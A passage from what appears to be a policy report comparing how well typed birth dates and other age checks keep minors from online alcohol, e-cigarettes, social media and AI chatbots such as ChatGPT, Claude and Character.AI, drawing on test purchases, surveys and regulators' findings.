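If we leave out the alcohol study's 16 failures unrelated to age checks in the same way, its buyers received 45 of 84 orders, or 54 percent. Those buyers were 18 to 20 and could more easily pass for 21 than a 15-year-old could pass for an adult, yet they received a much smaller share of their orders. Couriers refused 16 alcohol orders and no e-cigarette orders.

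For cigarettes, the federal measures did coincide with a large fall in the share of minors' online orders that were delivered. *Cigarette sales to minors via the internet*, by Williams, Derrick and Phillips, reports that in early 2014 ten minors aged 14 to 17 tried to buy from 68 popular vendors and received 32.4 percent of their orders. All the failed orders failed at payment, none because of an age check. The delivered orders all came from overseas sellers through the US Postal Service, which left most of them at the door and handed the rest to minors without checking their age. The comparison with 2003 is loose because the surviving vendors were a different and mostly foreign group.

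Congress later extended the cigarette rules to e-cigarettes, effective from 2021. The law now bans sending them by post, and according to the California Department of Public Health it requires sellers to label the packages and to use delivery services that check government identification and obtain a signature. In a test that researchers at the University of California San Diego published in November 2024, 16 people tried to buy flavoured e-cigarettes online. UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations* reports that 67 percent of 156 attempts ended in a delivery, and that 81 percent of the deliveries came by post despite the ban. In 78 percent of cases the buyer had no contact with the courier. Couriers scanned identification for 1 percent and only looked at it for another 6 percent.

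UC San Diego does not describe the buyers as minors, so the 67 percent does not measure under-age sales. The study does show that the required check almost never took place. This may be partly because couriers did not know what they were carrying. *From Click to Doorstep* (Leas, 2026), a presentation by one of the study's authors, reports that only 8.2 percent of retailers labelled the package as tobacco, as the law requires. Leas also notes that California routinely inspects physical shops but has no comparable system for online ones.

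In a smaller Californian test, *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California*, researchers posing as minors completed 12 of 23 purchases before the state banned flavoured products and 14 of 23 afterwards. The ban therefore had no visible effect on online sellers.

### Do teenagers buy alcohol online?

The wine trade's main objection to the 2012 study was that teenagers rarely buy alcohol online. In Fermentation's *Minors Don't Buy Alcohol Online*, wine blogger Tom Wark cited figures from Mothers Against Drunk Driving on where minors got their alcohol. The internet was not among the sources listed. About half of the minors named a relative or another person aged 21 or over, 22 percent named someone under 21, and 15 percent took it from a home.

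Wark also argued that the study had removed the real obstacles to buying alcohol online. Its buyers had a payment card, immunity from prosecution and no parent to hide from. An ordinary 16-year-old would need to plan a week or two ahead, pay for shipping, keep the charge off a parent's statement and be the one to answer the door, so it would be easier to ask a 21-year-old friend to buy the alcohol.

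A reader replied that the surveys had not offered "online" as an answer, so nobody could have chosen it. The same reader cited a 2006 survey in which 2 percent of American teenagers said they had bought alcohol online and 12 percent said they had a friend who had. The Wine and Spirits Wholesalers of America, whose members lose business when wineries ship directly to customers, paid for that survey. Still, 2 percent is a small share, so the survey does not refute Wark's point. Williams and Ribisl did not claim to know how many minors buy alcohol online and called for research on it. Their study was also biased toward understating how easily minors can do so, because they forbade buyers to use a parent's or friend's licence, which minors had told the team they could easily get and would willingly use.

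The best data on demand concern e-cigarettes, and they mostly support Wark. *How do underage youth access e-cigarettes*, a review of surveys, found that under-age users relied mainly on friends. Between 3 and 16 percent of current users named online shops as a main source, with a weighted average of 8 percent. *The Effect of Online Sales Bans on E-Cigarette Use* (Aksu, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2025) used four national surveys to compare states with and without such bans. The bans slightly reduced online buying by young people, who seem to have switched to shops and friends, and vaping did not measurably fall. The estimates rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a drop of more than 3.6 percent of the earlier vaping rate. Teenagers may behave differently with alcohol, but it is heavier to ship and already in many homes, and both differences make buying it online less attractive.

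In 2023, both sides of a trade dispute cited the 2012 results while an advisory group on Colorado's liquor laws was discussing direct shipping to consumers. According to Golden Moon Distillery's *Misrepresentations of Facts in Public Comment on Direct to Consumer Sales (DTC)* (2023), the letter in which Gould made his remarks about carriers, the state's wholesalers had told the group that vendors turned down only 12 percent of minors' orders. Gould called this misleading and answered that 28 percent had been rejected, 39 percent had failed because of age verification and 55 percent had never arrived.

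All four numbers come from the paper. The wholesalers' 12 percent leaves out every refusal at the door. Gould's 39 percent includes the 11 packages that were returned because nobody was home, and his 55 percent also counts declined cards and discontinued products as if they protected minors. The 28 percent figure is the best measure of what the age checks did. Gould made a stronger case when he objected that the wholesalers had called a 2011 test "recent" and that a single order per vendor in one state is weak evidence about Colorado's carriers twelve years later.

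### What the second checkpoint adds

In the alcohol study, age checks at delivery stopped more orders than checks at checkout, 16 against 12. Yet drivers tried to check age for only 30 of 61 packages, not counting those returned because nobody was there to receive them. They correctly refused delivery in 16 of those 30 cases. If they had tried every time and been no more careful, the buyers would have received about 28 orders instead of 45, a cut of more than a third. Training drivers to read a licence could have prevented most of the remaining deliveries. Only 15 of the 72 jurisdictions that Colbert and colleagues reviewed required any training for people who deliver alcohol.

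Document checks at checkout stopped all five orders on which vendors tried them, but those buyers had to submit their own licences. A 17-year-old could upload a parent's licence, which a courier checking ID at the door could catch. The courier, however, depends on the seller to mark the package and pay for the service. A seller can address both weaknesses by verifying age before shipping and requiring a face-to-face check on delivery. An AI assistant can use only the online check because it has no delivery at which to check ID.

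Age checks on delivery work when somebody has something to lose by skipping them. Williams and Ribisl cite studies in which compliance checks and active enforcement cut under-age sales in American shops by as much as half. Nobody in the San Diego test seems to have faced such enforcement, and a British delivery rider has no legal responsibility for the sale. The online equivalent would be regular test purchases, with penalties for the seller and the courier. These purchases would also show whether the 2011 failure rates still hold.

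## Why does a typed birth date fail, and what does it still achieve?

An operator that relies on a date field can't check the visitor's answer, whereas a courier at the door can compare a licence with the face of the person holding it. Visitors below the age limit are the ones with a reason to lie, and if one of them types 1 January 1990, the operator can't tell that answer from an adult's.

The required answer is also easy to guess. Most of the e-cigarette gates that Dhesi and Apthorpe examined showed the required age on the button. A date field reveals less, but a 14-year-old who doesn't know whether the limit is 16, 18 or 21 can enter a year early enough to satisfy all three.

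Lying about age takes almost no effort. For BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'*, reporters opened accounts on several major platforms with new email addresses and an age over 18, and no platform asked for proof. The risk of losing the account later is also small. In a survey for *Behind the screen* (2025), a report by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, 10 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds with their own social media accounts said a service had closed one in the first nine months of 2024 because they were too young. An 11-year-old can therefore get an account only by lying, and will probably keep it.

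Most of the alcohol brand websites that Barry and colleagues tested did not block a second attempt, so a visitor refused after typing a true date could go back and type a different one. A child who answers truthfully out of habit may learn from the refusal that the date was the problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 1,000 minors reach an age gate, where 600 lie at once and 400 enter their true birth dates. The gate blocks those 400, and 320 of them (80 percent) try again with an earlier birth date. If the site keeps no record of refusals, all 320 get in, for a total of 920. If the site does keep a record and only a quarter of those who try again find a way around the block, 80 of them get in, for a total of 680.

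A neutral question, which does not reveal the age limit, affects the 600 instead. Suppose it leads 200 of them to answer truthfully and everything else stays the same.

| Gate | Lie at once | Answer truthfully | Try again | Succeed on retry | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no record | 600 | 400 | 320 | 320 | 920 |
| Plain question, refusals stored | 600 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 680 |
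| Neutral question, no record | 400 | 600 | 480 | 480 | 880 |
| Neutral question, refusals stored | 400 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 520 |

The neutral question alone keeps out only 40 more minors, because four in five of those who answer truthfully then change their answer. Storing refusals keeps out 240 more, and the two measures together keep out 400. An operator that words the question carefully but allows a second try therefore gains very little.

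Neither measure stops a minor who lies on the first try. If 900 of the 1,000 did so, storing refusals would cut the number admitted only from 980 to 920.

### Neutral questions and stored refusals in practice

Large platforms have used both measures. eSafety asked eight services how they had checked ages between January and July 2024. At sign-up, seven asked for a birth date and relied on it alone, and the eighth, Reddit, did not ask for one. The age gates on Discord, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were neutral, according to the same report.

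All five services still had to ban children for being under 13, so neutral questions let some through. We can't tell from this how many more would have got in if the question had stated the age limit. The wording may matter less on these platforms than on an unfamiliar website, because a child may already have heard at school that Instagram is for people aged 13 and over.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also stored refusals. Anyone who entered a birth date that made them under 13 saw a generic error message, which helps to hide the reason for the refusal, and two such entries in a row led to a 12-hour block. But a child who entered their true birth year once and then changed it to 1990 would have got through without being blocked, and one who was blocked could try again once the block ended.

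In Australia, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps since 10 December 2025 to keep people under 16 from having accounts. In its March 2026 compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator eSafety said it was good practice to temporarily block users who enter an under-16 birth date. It also found that some platforms limited these blocks to "mere hours", so a child refused one day could succeed the next by entering an earlier birth date.

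There is little evidence that these measures change behaviour. In the tests of alcohol websites, researchers typed the dates themselves. eSafety described what platforms did but didn't count the children who gave up. An Ofcom survey comes closest to recording retries. About a quarter of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile said they had changed its birth date since creating it, as did 37 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds on TikTok. These figures can't serve as retry rates because, as Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024) points out, some children may have meant that a platform refused their real date at sign-up and they then entered an older one, while others may have corrected a false age.

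Platforms can also give users who answered honestly a chance to reverse their answer. Before the Australian rule took effect, at least one wrote to users who had declared an age under 16 and offered them an age check in case they had listed it wrongly. It told eSafety, the regulator, that it wanted to avoid shutting out people who had made a mistake. eSafety thought it obvious that many children under 16 would "have a go" at the check.

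### How many children have a false age?

The survey behind those British figures ran in August 2024 and covered 1,709 social media users aged 8 to 17. For each child with a profile, Ofcom estimated the age the platform has on record, or "user age". Of these children, 22 percent had a user age of 18 or over. Among those aged 8 to 15, 36 percent had a user age of at least 16.

A fifth of the children did not know what age they had given at sign-up, so Ofcom estimated their user age from how long they had been on the platform, assuming a minimum joining age of 13. If a child had profiles with different ages, it used the oldest. Ofcom regards the results as minimum estimates, partly because children may not admit to using a platform under age.

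The 22 percent includes only children whom a platform records as adults, and many more had given a false date. The platforms in the survey required users to be at least 13, so Ofcom calculated a user age of 13 or more for every 8- to 12-year-old with a profile. About a third of these children had a user age of at least 16, and 17 percent had one of at least 18.

Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) put the share of children with an adult user age at 32 percent, a figure that still circulates. That pilot did not account for children who had since changed their birth date, so the later fall to 22 percent does not show improvement. The later waves are comparable, and in May 2025, after four of them, Ofcom's *Notification of proposed changes to the Children’s Online User Ages research* (2025) reported "minimal changes in trends" between waves. Over the year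 to August 2024, platforms asked more children to prove their age, but the share of children with an adult user age stayed level. Among 8- to 12-year-olds on Facebook, for example, the share asked for proof rose from 16 to 39 percent.

Ofcom has since cancelled the fifth wave. According to *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, the method is "no longer feasible" now that Ofcom's child-protection codes are in force. The 2024 figures therefore describe British platforms at a time when most relied on typed dates.

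Australia's newest figures come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which surveyed about 1,000 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents in March and April 2026. It found that 42.1 percent of the children had an account on a restricted platform, down from 52.4 percent before the law took effect. Listing an age of 16 or above was the most common way around the rule, at 37.1 percent, apparently of those who still held accounts. The main reason children gave for still having an account, at 50.2 percent, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, so many of them had no need to give a new false age. eSafety notes that platforms may have missed some accounts in their first removals because the declared age was over 16, which means that children who had given their real age were easier to find and remove.

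Parents often know about the accounts and help set them up. In eSafety's 2024 survey, 77 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds with their own accounts had help setting up at least one, mostly from a parent or carer, and 84 percent said their parents knew. Such help doesn't always involve lying about the child's age, since YouTube allows children under 13 to have accounts linked to a parent's. But the same report cites research for the UK's data-protection regulator in which some parents agreed to enter a false age because they felt pressure to let the child join and feared the child would otherwise struggle socially.

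British parents gave similar reasons in interviews and focus groups that Ofcom published in 2022. Many did not want their children to miss out on what their friends were allowed to do, and some found the age limits arbitrary or cared more about a child's maturity. Neutral wording and stored refusals can do little to stop parents who already know the rule and have decided to ignore it.

### How one false date ages

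If an 11-year-old enters a birth date that makes them 15, the platform will treat them as 18 when they are 14, because the false age rises with the real one.

| Real age at sign-up | Age claimed | Real age when recorded as 16 | Real age when recorded as 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| 11 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

The child in the top row is Ofcom's example. He only wanted to meet a minimum age of 13, but at 13 he can see adult content, even though he never claimed to be an adult. On some platforms, a recorded age of 16 also gives access to direct messaging. Whoever typed the date may not have thought of any of this, particularly if it was a parent helping an 8-year-old.

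Lying about age is harder after sign-up than during it. In 2024, Facebook and Instagram accepted any eligible birth date from a new user, but asked for further evidence, such as a facial age estimate, if someone tried to change a recorded age from under 18 to over 18. A teenager who had given their true birth date at 13 would face this check if they claimed to be an adult before turning 18, but one who had signed up at 8 with a false date would already be recorded as an adult and would not need to change it.

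### What the date still does

The alcohol companies' own traffic figures suggest that a birth-date field turns away some people, though nobody knows how many were minors. On social media, the field is more useful for sorting the people who are allowed in. If 22 percent of British children with profiles had an adult user age in 2024, then up to 78 percent had a recorded age under 18, and the platforms could apply their restrictions for teenagers to them. According to eSafety, Instagram had an average of 1,088,980 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in Australia in the first seven months of that year, based on the ages people gave at sign-up. It put stricter privacy and content settings on such accounts by default. A 14-year-old could open an account without lying, so had less reason to lie than an 11-year-old.

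The effect of announcing a rule is harder to isolate. The British parents who found age limits arbitrary knew about them and helped their children anyway. In Australia, eSafety found that after the law took effect, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. That suggests a public age rule can change what families regard as normal. But the law came with a national advertising campaign and the removal or restriction of millions of accounts, so date fields probably contributed little to the change.

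A typed date also affects what an operator is legally considered to know. If a child under 13 gets an account by lying about their age, COPPA, the US children's privacy law, does not require a general-audience operator to get a parent's consent unless it learns the child's age in some other way. eSafety gives COPPA as one possible reason so many platforms chose 13 as their minimum age.

An operator can also remain unaware of its users' ages by not asking for them. Reddit told eSafety that it could not say how many of its Australian users were aged 13 to 17, because it neither collected ages nor inferred them. In eSafety's survey, 8 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had used Reddit that year.

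If a site records that somebody entered 2015 as their birth year and then admits the same browser with 1995, it has evidence that one of the dates is false. That may give a careful company a reason to block second attempts, as FTC staff recommend, and a less careful one a reason to discard the first entry so that it holds only the adult date.

### Do age gates mainly protect companies?

Barry suspected that alcohol companies asked for birth dates out of concern for their own liability. Dhesi and Apthorpe make a similar charge against e-cigarette sellers, calling their age gates "security theater." They conclude that the companies use them for "minimal legal compliance" rather than to meaningfully keep minors out.

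Their evidence about the gates themselves is strong. They started from 534 web addresses containing "vape" in a list of the ten million most popular and sorted the sites by hand. All but three of the gates they found relied on visitors' own claims about their age. Those three required an account login, which the researchers generously counted as verification because the seller might have checked something when the customer signed up.

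They inferred the motive from the gates' design. A seller that wanted legal cover would build a gate like these, but so would one that mainly wanted to avoid annoying adult customers. More than half of the e-cigarette sites showed no gate on arrival, which is odd if companies valued gates as legal protection, though the sites were in different countries and may have faced different laws.

The first screen also doesn't show whether a site checks age at checkout, but other evidence makes it unlikely that many sellers checked seriously at a later step. Dhesi and Apthorpe cite a 2023 study of 64 online vape shops in Washington DC, of which 76.3 percent let visitors reach the checkout page without verifying that they were over 21. Couriers in the test purchases almost never checked the age of people receiving e-cigarettes.

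A better test of a company's motive is how it responds when told that a typed date is false. According to eSafety, some platforms in Australia asked for proof, such as a lawyer's letter, before they would act on a parent's report that a child was under 16, but did not require the same proof from someone claiming to be a parent who said a child was 16 or older. In 2024, only two of the eight services, TikTok and Twitch, had tried to estimate how many of their users were under 13.

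However, four of the eight platforms (TikTok, Twitch, Snapchat and YouTube) used software in 2024 to look for children under 13 who had given a false date. A company that wanted only legal cover under COPPA would have little reason to do this, because it would then know the age of each child it found. The charge therefore fits the e-cigarette sellers better than it fits these four platforms.

A typed date also offers less legal protection than it used to. In July 2026, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) restated that self-declaration cannot be "highly effective", the standard that British law sets for keeping people under 18 away from pornography. In the United States, Meta settled claims by 48 states for $18 billion in August 2026. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to regular outside audits of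 its age checks and to specific targets for how often it mistakes minors for adults. Under those terms, Meta is accountable for these mistakes even when the user typed an adult's birth date.

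## How do AI assistants work out a user's age?

The companies behind the main AI assistants all start with what users say about their age, which may be a birth date, a confirmation that they are adults, or the birth date on an account they opened years ago. Most now also run software that looks for users under 18 among those who claimed to be adults, and several send disputed cases to an outside firm. The products differ most in how they treat someone who admits to being 15. ChatGPT gives that person a restricted version, Character.AI withholds its main feature, and Claude does not allow them an account.

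The table shows the arrangements in late 2026, except that the Meta AI and Grok rows describe January 2026 and the Replika row describes the age gate that Italy's regulator examined in 2025.

| Product | Minimum age | Stated age comes from | What prompts a further check | Who checks | A user treated as a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Birth date | Software predicts the user is under 18 | Persona | Gets ChatGPT for Teens |
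| Claude | 18 | Confirmation of being 18 or over | Signs of a minor in how the account is used | Yoti | Loses the account |
| Gemini | 13 in most countries, younger with a parent's consent | Birthday on the Google Account | Google can't confirm the user is old enough | Google, by credit card or ID | Gets extra content filters |
| Meta AI | 13 | Birth date on a Facebook or Instagram account | Software predicts a stated adult is a teenager | Yoti, on Instagram | Keeps the assistant, loses AI characters |
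| Grok | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Birth year, for explicit features | None known | None known | Has an optional Kids Mode |
| Character.AI | 13 in the US, 16 in Europe | Birth date | Login, activity and outside signals | Persona | Loses open-ended chat |
| Replika | 18 | Birth date | None known | None known | Can't register |

### ChatGPT's two versions

OpenAI began adding age prediction to ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of the product that replaced the earlier restrictions on teenagers' accounts. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI puts an account in that version if the user states an age from 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18.

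Either condition is enough, so a minor reaches the adult version only by giving a false date and then escaping the prediction as well. Suppose 60 percent of minors lied and the software missed a quarter of the liars. Then 15 percent of minors would get the adult version, against 60 percent with the date alone. (These figures are invented.)

OpenAI lists the user's stated age among the signals it uses to predict age, so the two checks are not independent. A teenager who enters a false adult birth date passes the first check and may also make the software more likely to misjudge them as an adult on the second. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal gets.

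Most of the other signals, such as hours of use, take time to build up, so on an account's first day the typed date is probably the most informative signal OpenAI has. The company says it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident or has incomplete information. If it applied that rule strictly, nearly every new adult would start in the teen version, so it presumably gives the typed date some weight.

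If an updated prediction later moves an adult's account into the teen version, OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify, but the user can ignore both and keep using the account with the restrictions. Adults can have the restrictions removed by verifying their age through Persona, after which OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. This lets adults who dislike the profiling end it, but it would also mean that a 16-year-old who got an older friend to pose for the selfie faced no further scrutiny.

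The settings page shows only an age category and doesn't let users edit their date of birth. A teenager who regrets giving their real date of birth can't change it, but this design doesn't stop them from opening a second account with a different one.

The teen version of ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It should avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. It steers pupils who seem to want a quick homework answer towards step-by-step help, and it carries no advertisements. Parents who link their account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. The headline on Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, describes a product that "doesn't talk about sex or suicide", but OpenAI promises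 only to reduce exposure.

A teenager who mainly wants help with schoolwork loses little by giving an AI assistant their real birth date, so the typed date should be more reliable there than on a service that turns minors away.

### Claude's adults-only rule

Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a help page from May 2026, sets a minimum age of 18 for its AI assistant and requires new users to confirm that they meet it. Nobody checks the answer at that point. Anyone who admits to being under 18 doesn't get an account, so Anthropic's later checks apply only to people who claimed to be adults.

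Those checks look for signs that a user is a minor. The help page doesn't list the signs, but in December 2025 Anthropic said its software flagged users who said in conversation that they were under 18, and that it was developing a way to detect subtler signs. When the signs are strong enough, Anthropic disables the account and emails a link to Yoti, a British age-checking company. The user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an identity document or share an "over 18" credential from Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, and a pass restores the account.

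An adult mistaken for a teenager can still use ChatGPT but loses access to Anthropic's assistant until Yoti clears them. Anthropic therefore has more reason than OpenAI to wait for stronger evidence before it acts, although waiting leaves more minors on the service. The section on the accuracy of stronger checks covers how often each company's software is wrong.

Anthropic has one source of evidence about a user's age that doesn't depend on its own sign-up screen. New laws in certain US states require app stores to pass on an age signal, and the Claude mobile app refuses anyone whom Apple's or Google's store reports as under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company can't correct a wrong signal, because the age comes from the user's Apple or Google account. A parent may have set that age years ago while creating a family group. The restriction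 applies only to the mobile app, so a teenager refused there could still try Claude's website.

The 18-and-over rule covers only Anthropic's own product. Other companies can build services for minors on the same models, and Anthropic asks them to add safeguards, which may include age verification. A 14-year-old may therefore use a Claude model through another company's app without breaking any rule.

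### Gemini, Meta AI and Grok

Users sign in to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, with a Google Account that already holds their birthday, so Google doesn't need to ask for it again. Google says the minimum age for a personal account is 13 in most countries and higher in some, such as 14 in Spain and 16 in Slovenia. The minimum for a work account is 18. Children below the minimum can use Gemini if a parent switches it on through Family Link, Google's parental-control app, but Google doesn't offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

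Google then checks whether the account fits the birthday. It may look at how long the account has existed, how its owner uses it and whether it has a payment method attached. In the United States, the company also uses people's searches and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched, according to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*. This gives it far more evidence than a new chatbot account would, since many users have had the same Google login for a decade. When Google can't confirm that somebody is old enough, it applies the protective settings, which adults can lift with a credit card or a government ID.

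Gemini has filters for signed-in minors that are meant to stop it from claiming to be a person or playing a harmful character. Google warns parents that the filters are not perfect.

Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram, likewise uses the birth date on the account, even if a child entered a false one years earlier. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, while it built a version with parental controls. The suspension covers users who gave a teenage birth date and users who gave an adult one but whom Meta's software classifies as teenagers. Both groups can still use the general assistant.

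Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the weakest age checks of the large products in the tests that exist. Its terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for users under 18. When a reporter from The Verge tried its video generator in August 2025, the app asked once for a birth year and required no proof before producing explicit material. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, assessed Grok in January 2026 and criticised it for having no real age check. It also found that Kids Mode, which a parent has to switch on, still let harmful content through.

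That same month, Grok drew worldwide criticism for making sexual images of real people on request. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that X, the social platform that carries Grok, responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers, among other restrictions. A paywall does not check age, although it requires a payment card, which a 13-year-old may not have.

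### Using an assistant without an account

Every method so far depends on an account, but ChatGPT and Gemini also answer people who don't have one. The Tom's Guide article *You can now use Google Gemini without an account* reported in March 2025 that guests could use only one of Google's smaller models. Google still lets people use some features of the web app without signing in.

A guest has no recorded birthday and no account history, so an assistant can't use a stated age or predict one from the account. Google's added filters for minors apply only to minors who are signed in. OpenAI describes its prediction system as a judgement about accounts, and its description doesn't cover guests. The ordinary content rules still apply to everybody, but a 15-year-old may be able to avoid the teen version by signing out, without lying about their age.

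Koh calls Anthropic the strictest of the companies she compares, partly because it requires every user to register. Registration is a weak age check by itself, since users can still lie, but it gives the company an account that it can monitor and close.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk to invented or borrowed characters, from historical figures to cartoon heroes, and many of its users have been teenagers. For its first three years, it relied on the birth dates users typed in to check their age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives the minimum age as 16 in its guide for schools and families and warns that users "can easily enter a fake age".

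In October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company limited minors to two hours a day in the meantime and promised an age-assurance system. Minors could still make videos and use Stories, a feature for setting up scenes between characters.

Character.AI combines its own software with checks by Persona, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes. The software first uses login details, activity on the platform and signals from other companies, and Character.AI expected this to settle most cases without asking for a document. PiunikaWeb (2025) found in November that the verification option existed only in the United States and had not reached everyone there. Some adults whom the software had marked as minors could not submit an ID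 and had to write to customer support.

*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a complaint Kentucky's attorney general filed in January 2026, alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. It cites a journalist's test from March 2025, in which a minor could avoid the teen settings by opening a new account with an older date, but that was eight months before the new system started. For the period afterwards, the complaint relies on "information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but has not yet established. The allegation is plausible because the company had not finished introducing the system, but it is not based on a measurement.

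The company's own records give a better indication of the earlier problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice that a coalition of state attorneys general filed in the company's bankruptcy case in October 2026. By March 2025, people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That share, about one in ten, is a minimum because it leaves out minors who claimed to be adults. The states argue that the company probably recorded many other minors as adults, but their notice doesn't estimate how many.

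Those 2.1 million gave their real age range, or something close to it, when Character.AI still let teenagers chat. Since November 2025, teenagers who give their real age have lost access to chat, the feature most of them came for. A typed birth date is therefore probably a less reliable guide to age now than when those records began, so the software has more to do.

The states want any buyer of Character.AI to use age assurance that doesn't rely only on self-declared birth dates. They also object that the ban on open-ended chat is voluntary, so a new owner could drop it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service was still running and that the company expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. If no suitable buyer came forward, it would close the platform.

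### Replika and the Italian regulator

Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka, lets users create a single artificial friend or partner and talk to it over months or years. It is the clearest case of a regulator finding that a chatbot had no age gate and then examining the one added later.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the company behind the chatbot app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka's terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for those under 18, but the app did not enforce either rule and asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The Garante also found that the app did not block users or change its behaviour when they said they were minors, and that some of its replies were unsuitable for children. It held that Luka could not rely on a contract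 to justify using children's data, because under Italian law the children were too young to make one.

Luka then added an age gate that asked for a birth date, refused people under 18, and made them wait before trying again. In April 2025 the Garante fined the company 5 million euros, a decision it published in May. The fine covered the earlier lack of an age check and Luka's failure to identify a proper legal basis for its data use or explain that use clearly to users. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app.

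Meanwhile, the Garante had tested the new age gate and found it still deficient in several respects. Users could reportedly change the birth date in their profile without any check after registering, and could get around the waiting period by opening a private browser window. The block seems to have relied on a record of the refusal stored in the browser, like the blocking cookies on alcohol websites. Luka could have fixed both faults easily, but the Garante had objected in 2023 to the absence of any real verification, and a date field does not verify age.

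ChatGPT's current settings avoid the first fault because users can't edit their birth date. The second fault is harder to judge from outside, because a company can record refusals on its own servers as well as in the browser.

### How many minors use chatbots?

Surveys show that most American teenagers have used AI chatbots, but few surveys distinguish permitted use from use that breaks the rules. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions, and more than half used them at least a few times a month. The Kentucky complaint cites these figures as a sign of danger, but they don't show how many teenagers passed age checks they should have failed, because Character.AI and several other products accepted teenagers at the time.

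Claude offers a cleaner test because it has never been open to minors. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64 percent used AI chatbots. ChatGPT was used by 59 percent, Gemini by 23 percent, Meta AI by 20 percent, Character.AI by 9 percent and Claude by 3 percent. With roughly 21 million Americans in that age group, 3 percent would be about 600,000 people, none of whom should have had access. The estimate is rough, because a small percentage in a survey of this size has a wide margin of error and some teenagers may have used Claude on a parent's account or through another company's app. Pew carried out the survey before Anthropic published its current age-assurance page, and no later figure shows whether the checks have reduced the number.

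Tests of the sign-up screens have been informal. In 2025, Common Sense Media examined three companion apps, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and concluded that teenagers could get around the age limits with a false birth date, including on the two adults-only apps. Its testers did not try a fixed set of dates on a fixed sample of apps and record the refusals, as Barry and colleagues did for alcohol brands, so there is no success rate to compare.

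App store reviews suggest that users notice the problem too. *Age Matters* (2026), a study of age-related complaints about apps in general, found 248 reviews that discussed age verification, and a recurring complaint was that minors gave a false age when they created an account. Reviewers are not a representative group, so the number is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Users may also reveal their age in conversation after sign-up. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined teenagers' own accounts of relying on companion chatbots, and in some of them the chatbot continued a sexualised conversation after the user had disclosed their age. The Garante had made the same complaint about Replika three years earlier. In such cases, whether or not the age gate had failed, the company had the user's age in the chat text and did not act on it.

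The same study includes a user who left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan, because they feared that hackers might identify them. A company that counts only passes and failures would miss this user. If they were an adult, the check drove away a legitimate customer, and if they were a minor, they may have moved to an app that asked only for a birth date.

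## Does the alcohol comparison hold for AI assistants?

Users could reportedly get around Replika's age gate in much the same way as visitors got around those on alcohol websites. Resemblances like this suggest a simple argument:

1. Typed birth dates did not keep minors off alcohol websites.
2. AI products ask for a date or a declaration of age in the same way, and nobody checks the answer.
3. Minors have at least as much reason to lie to an AI product as to an alcohol website.
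4. Typed birth dates will therefore not keep minors away from the adult features of AI products.

### Testing the premises

The alcohol studies show that a date field can't stop a minor who is willing to lie. This is narrower than the claim in the argument, because researchers typed the dates and nobody counted real minors. How much this weakness matters for AI products depends on how many minors are willing to lie.

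Most of the large English-language products take the user's word for their age at sign-up. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compares the published policies of six romantic AI platforms. Under the policies of the companion apps Replika and Nomi, the services are for adults and the companies may delete under-age accounts, but the policies describe no way of finding those accounts. The Chinese platforms in the comparison use real-name verification. On one of them, Maoxiang, a verified minor can't leave the restricted mode before turning 18. The policies show only what companies promise, but the Chinese examples show that a companion app can work without self-declaration if its users give up some anonymity.

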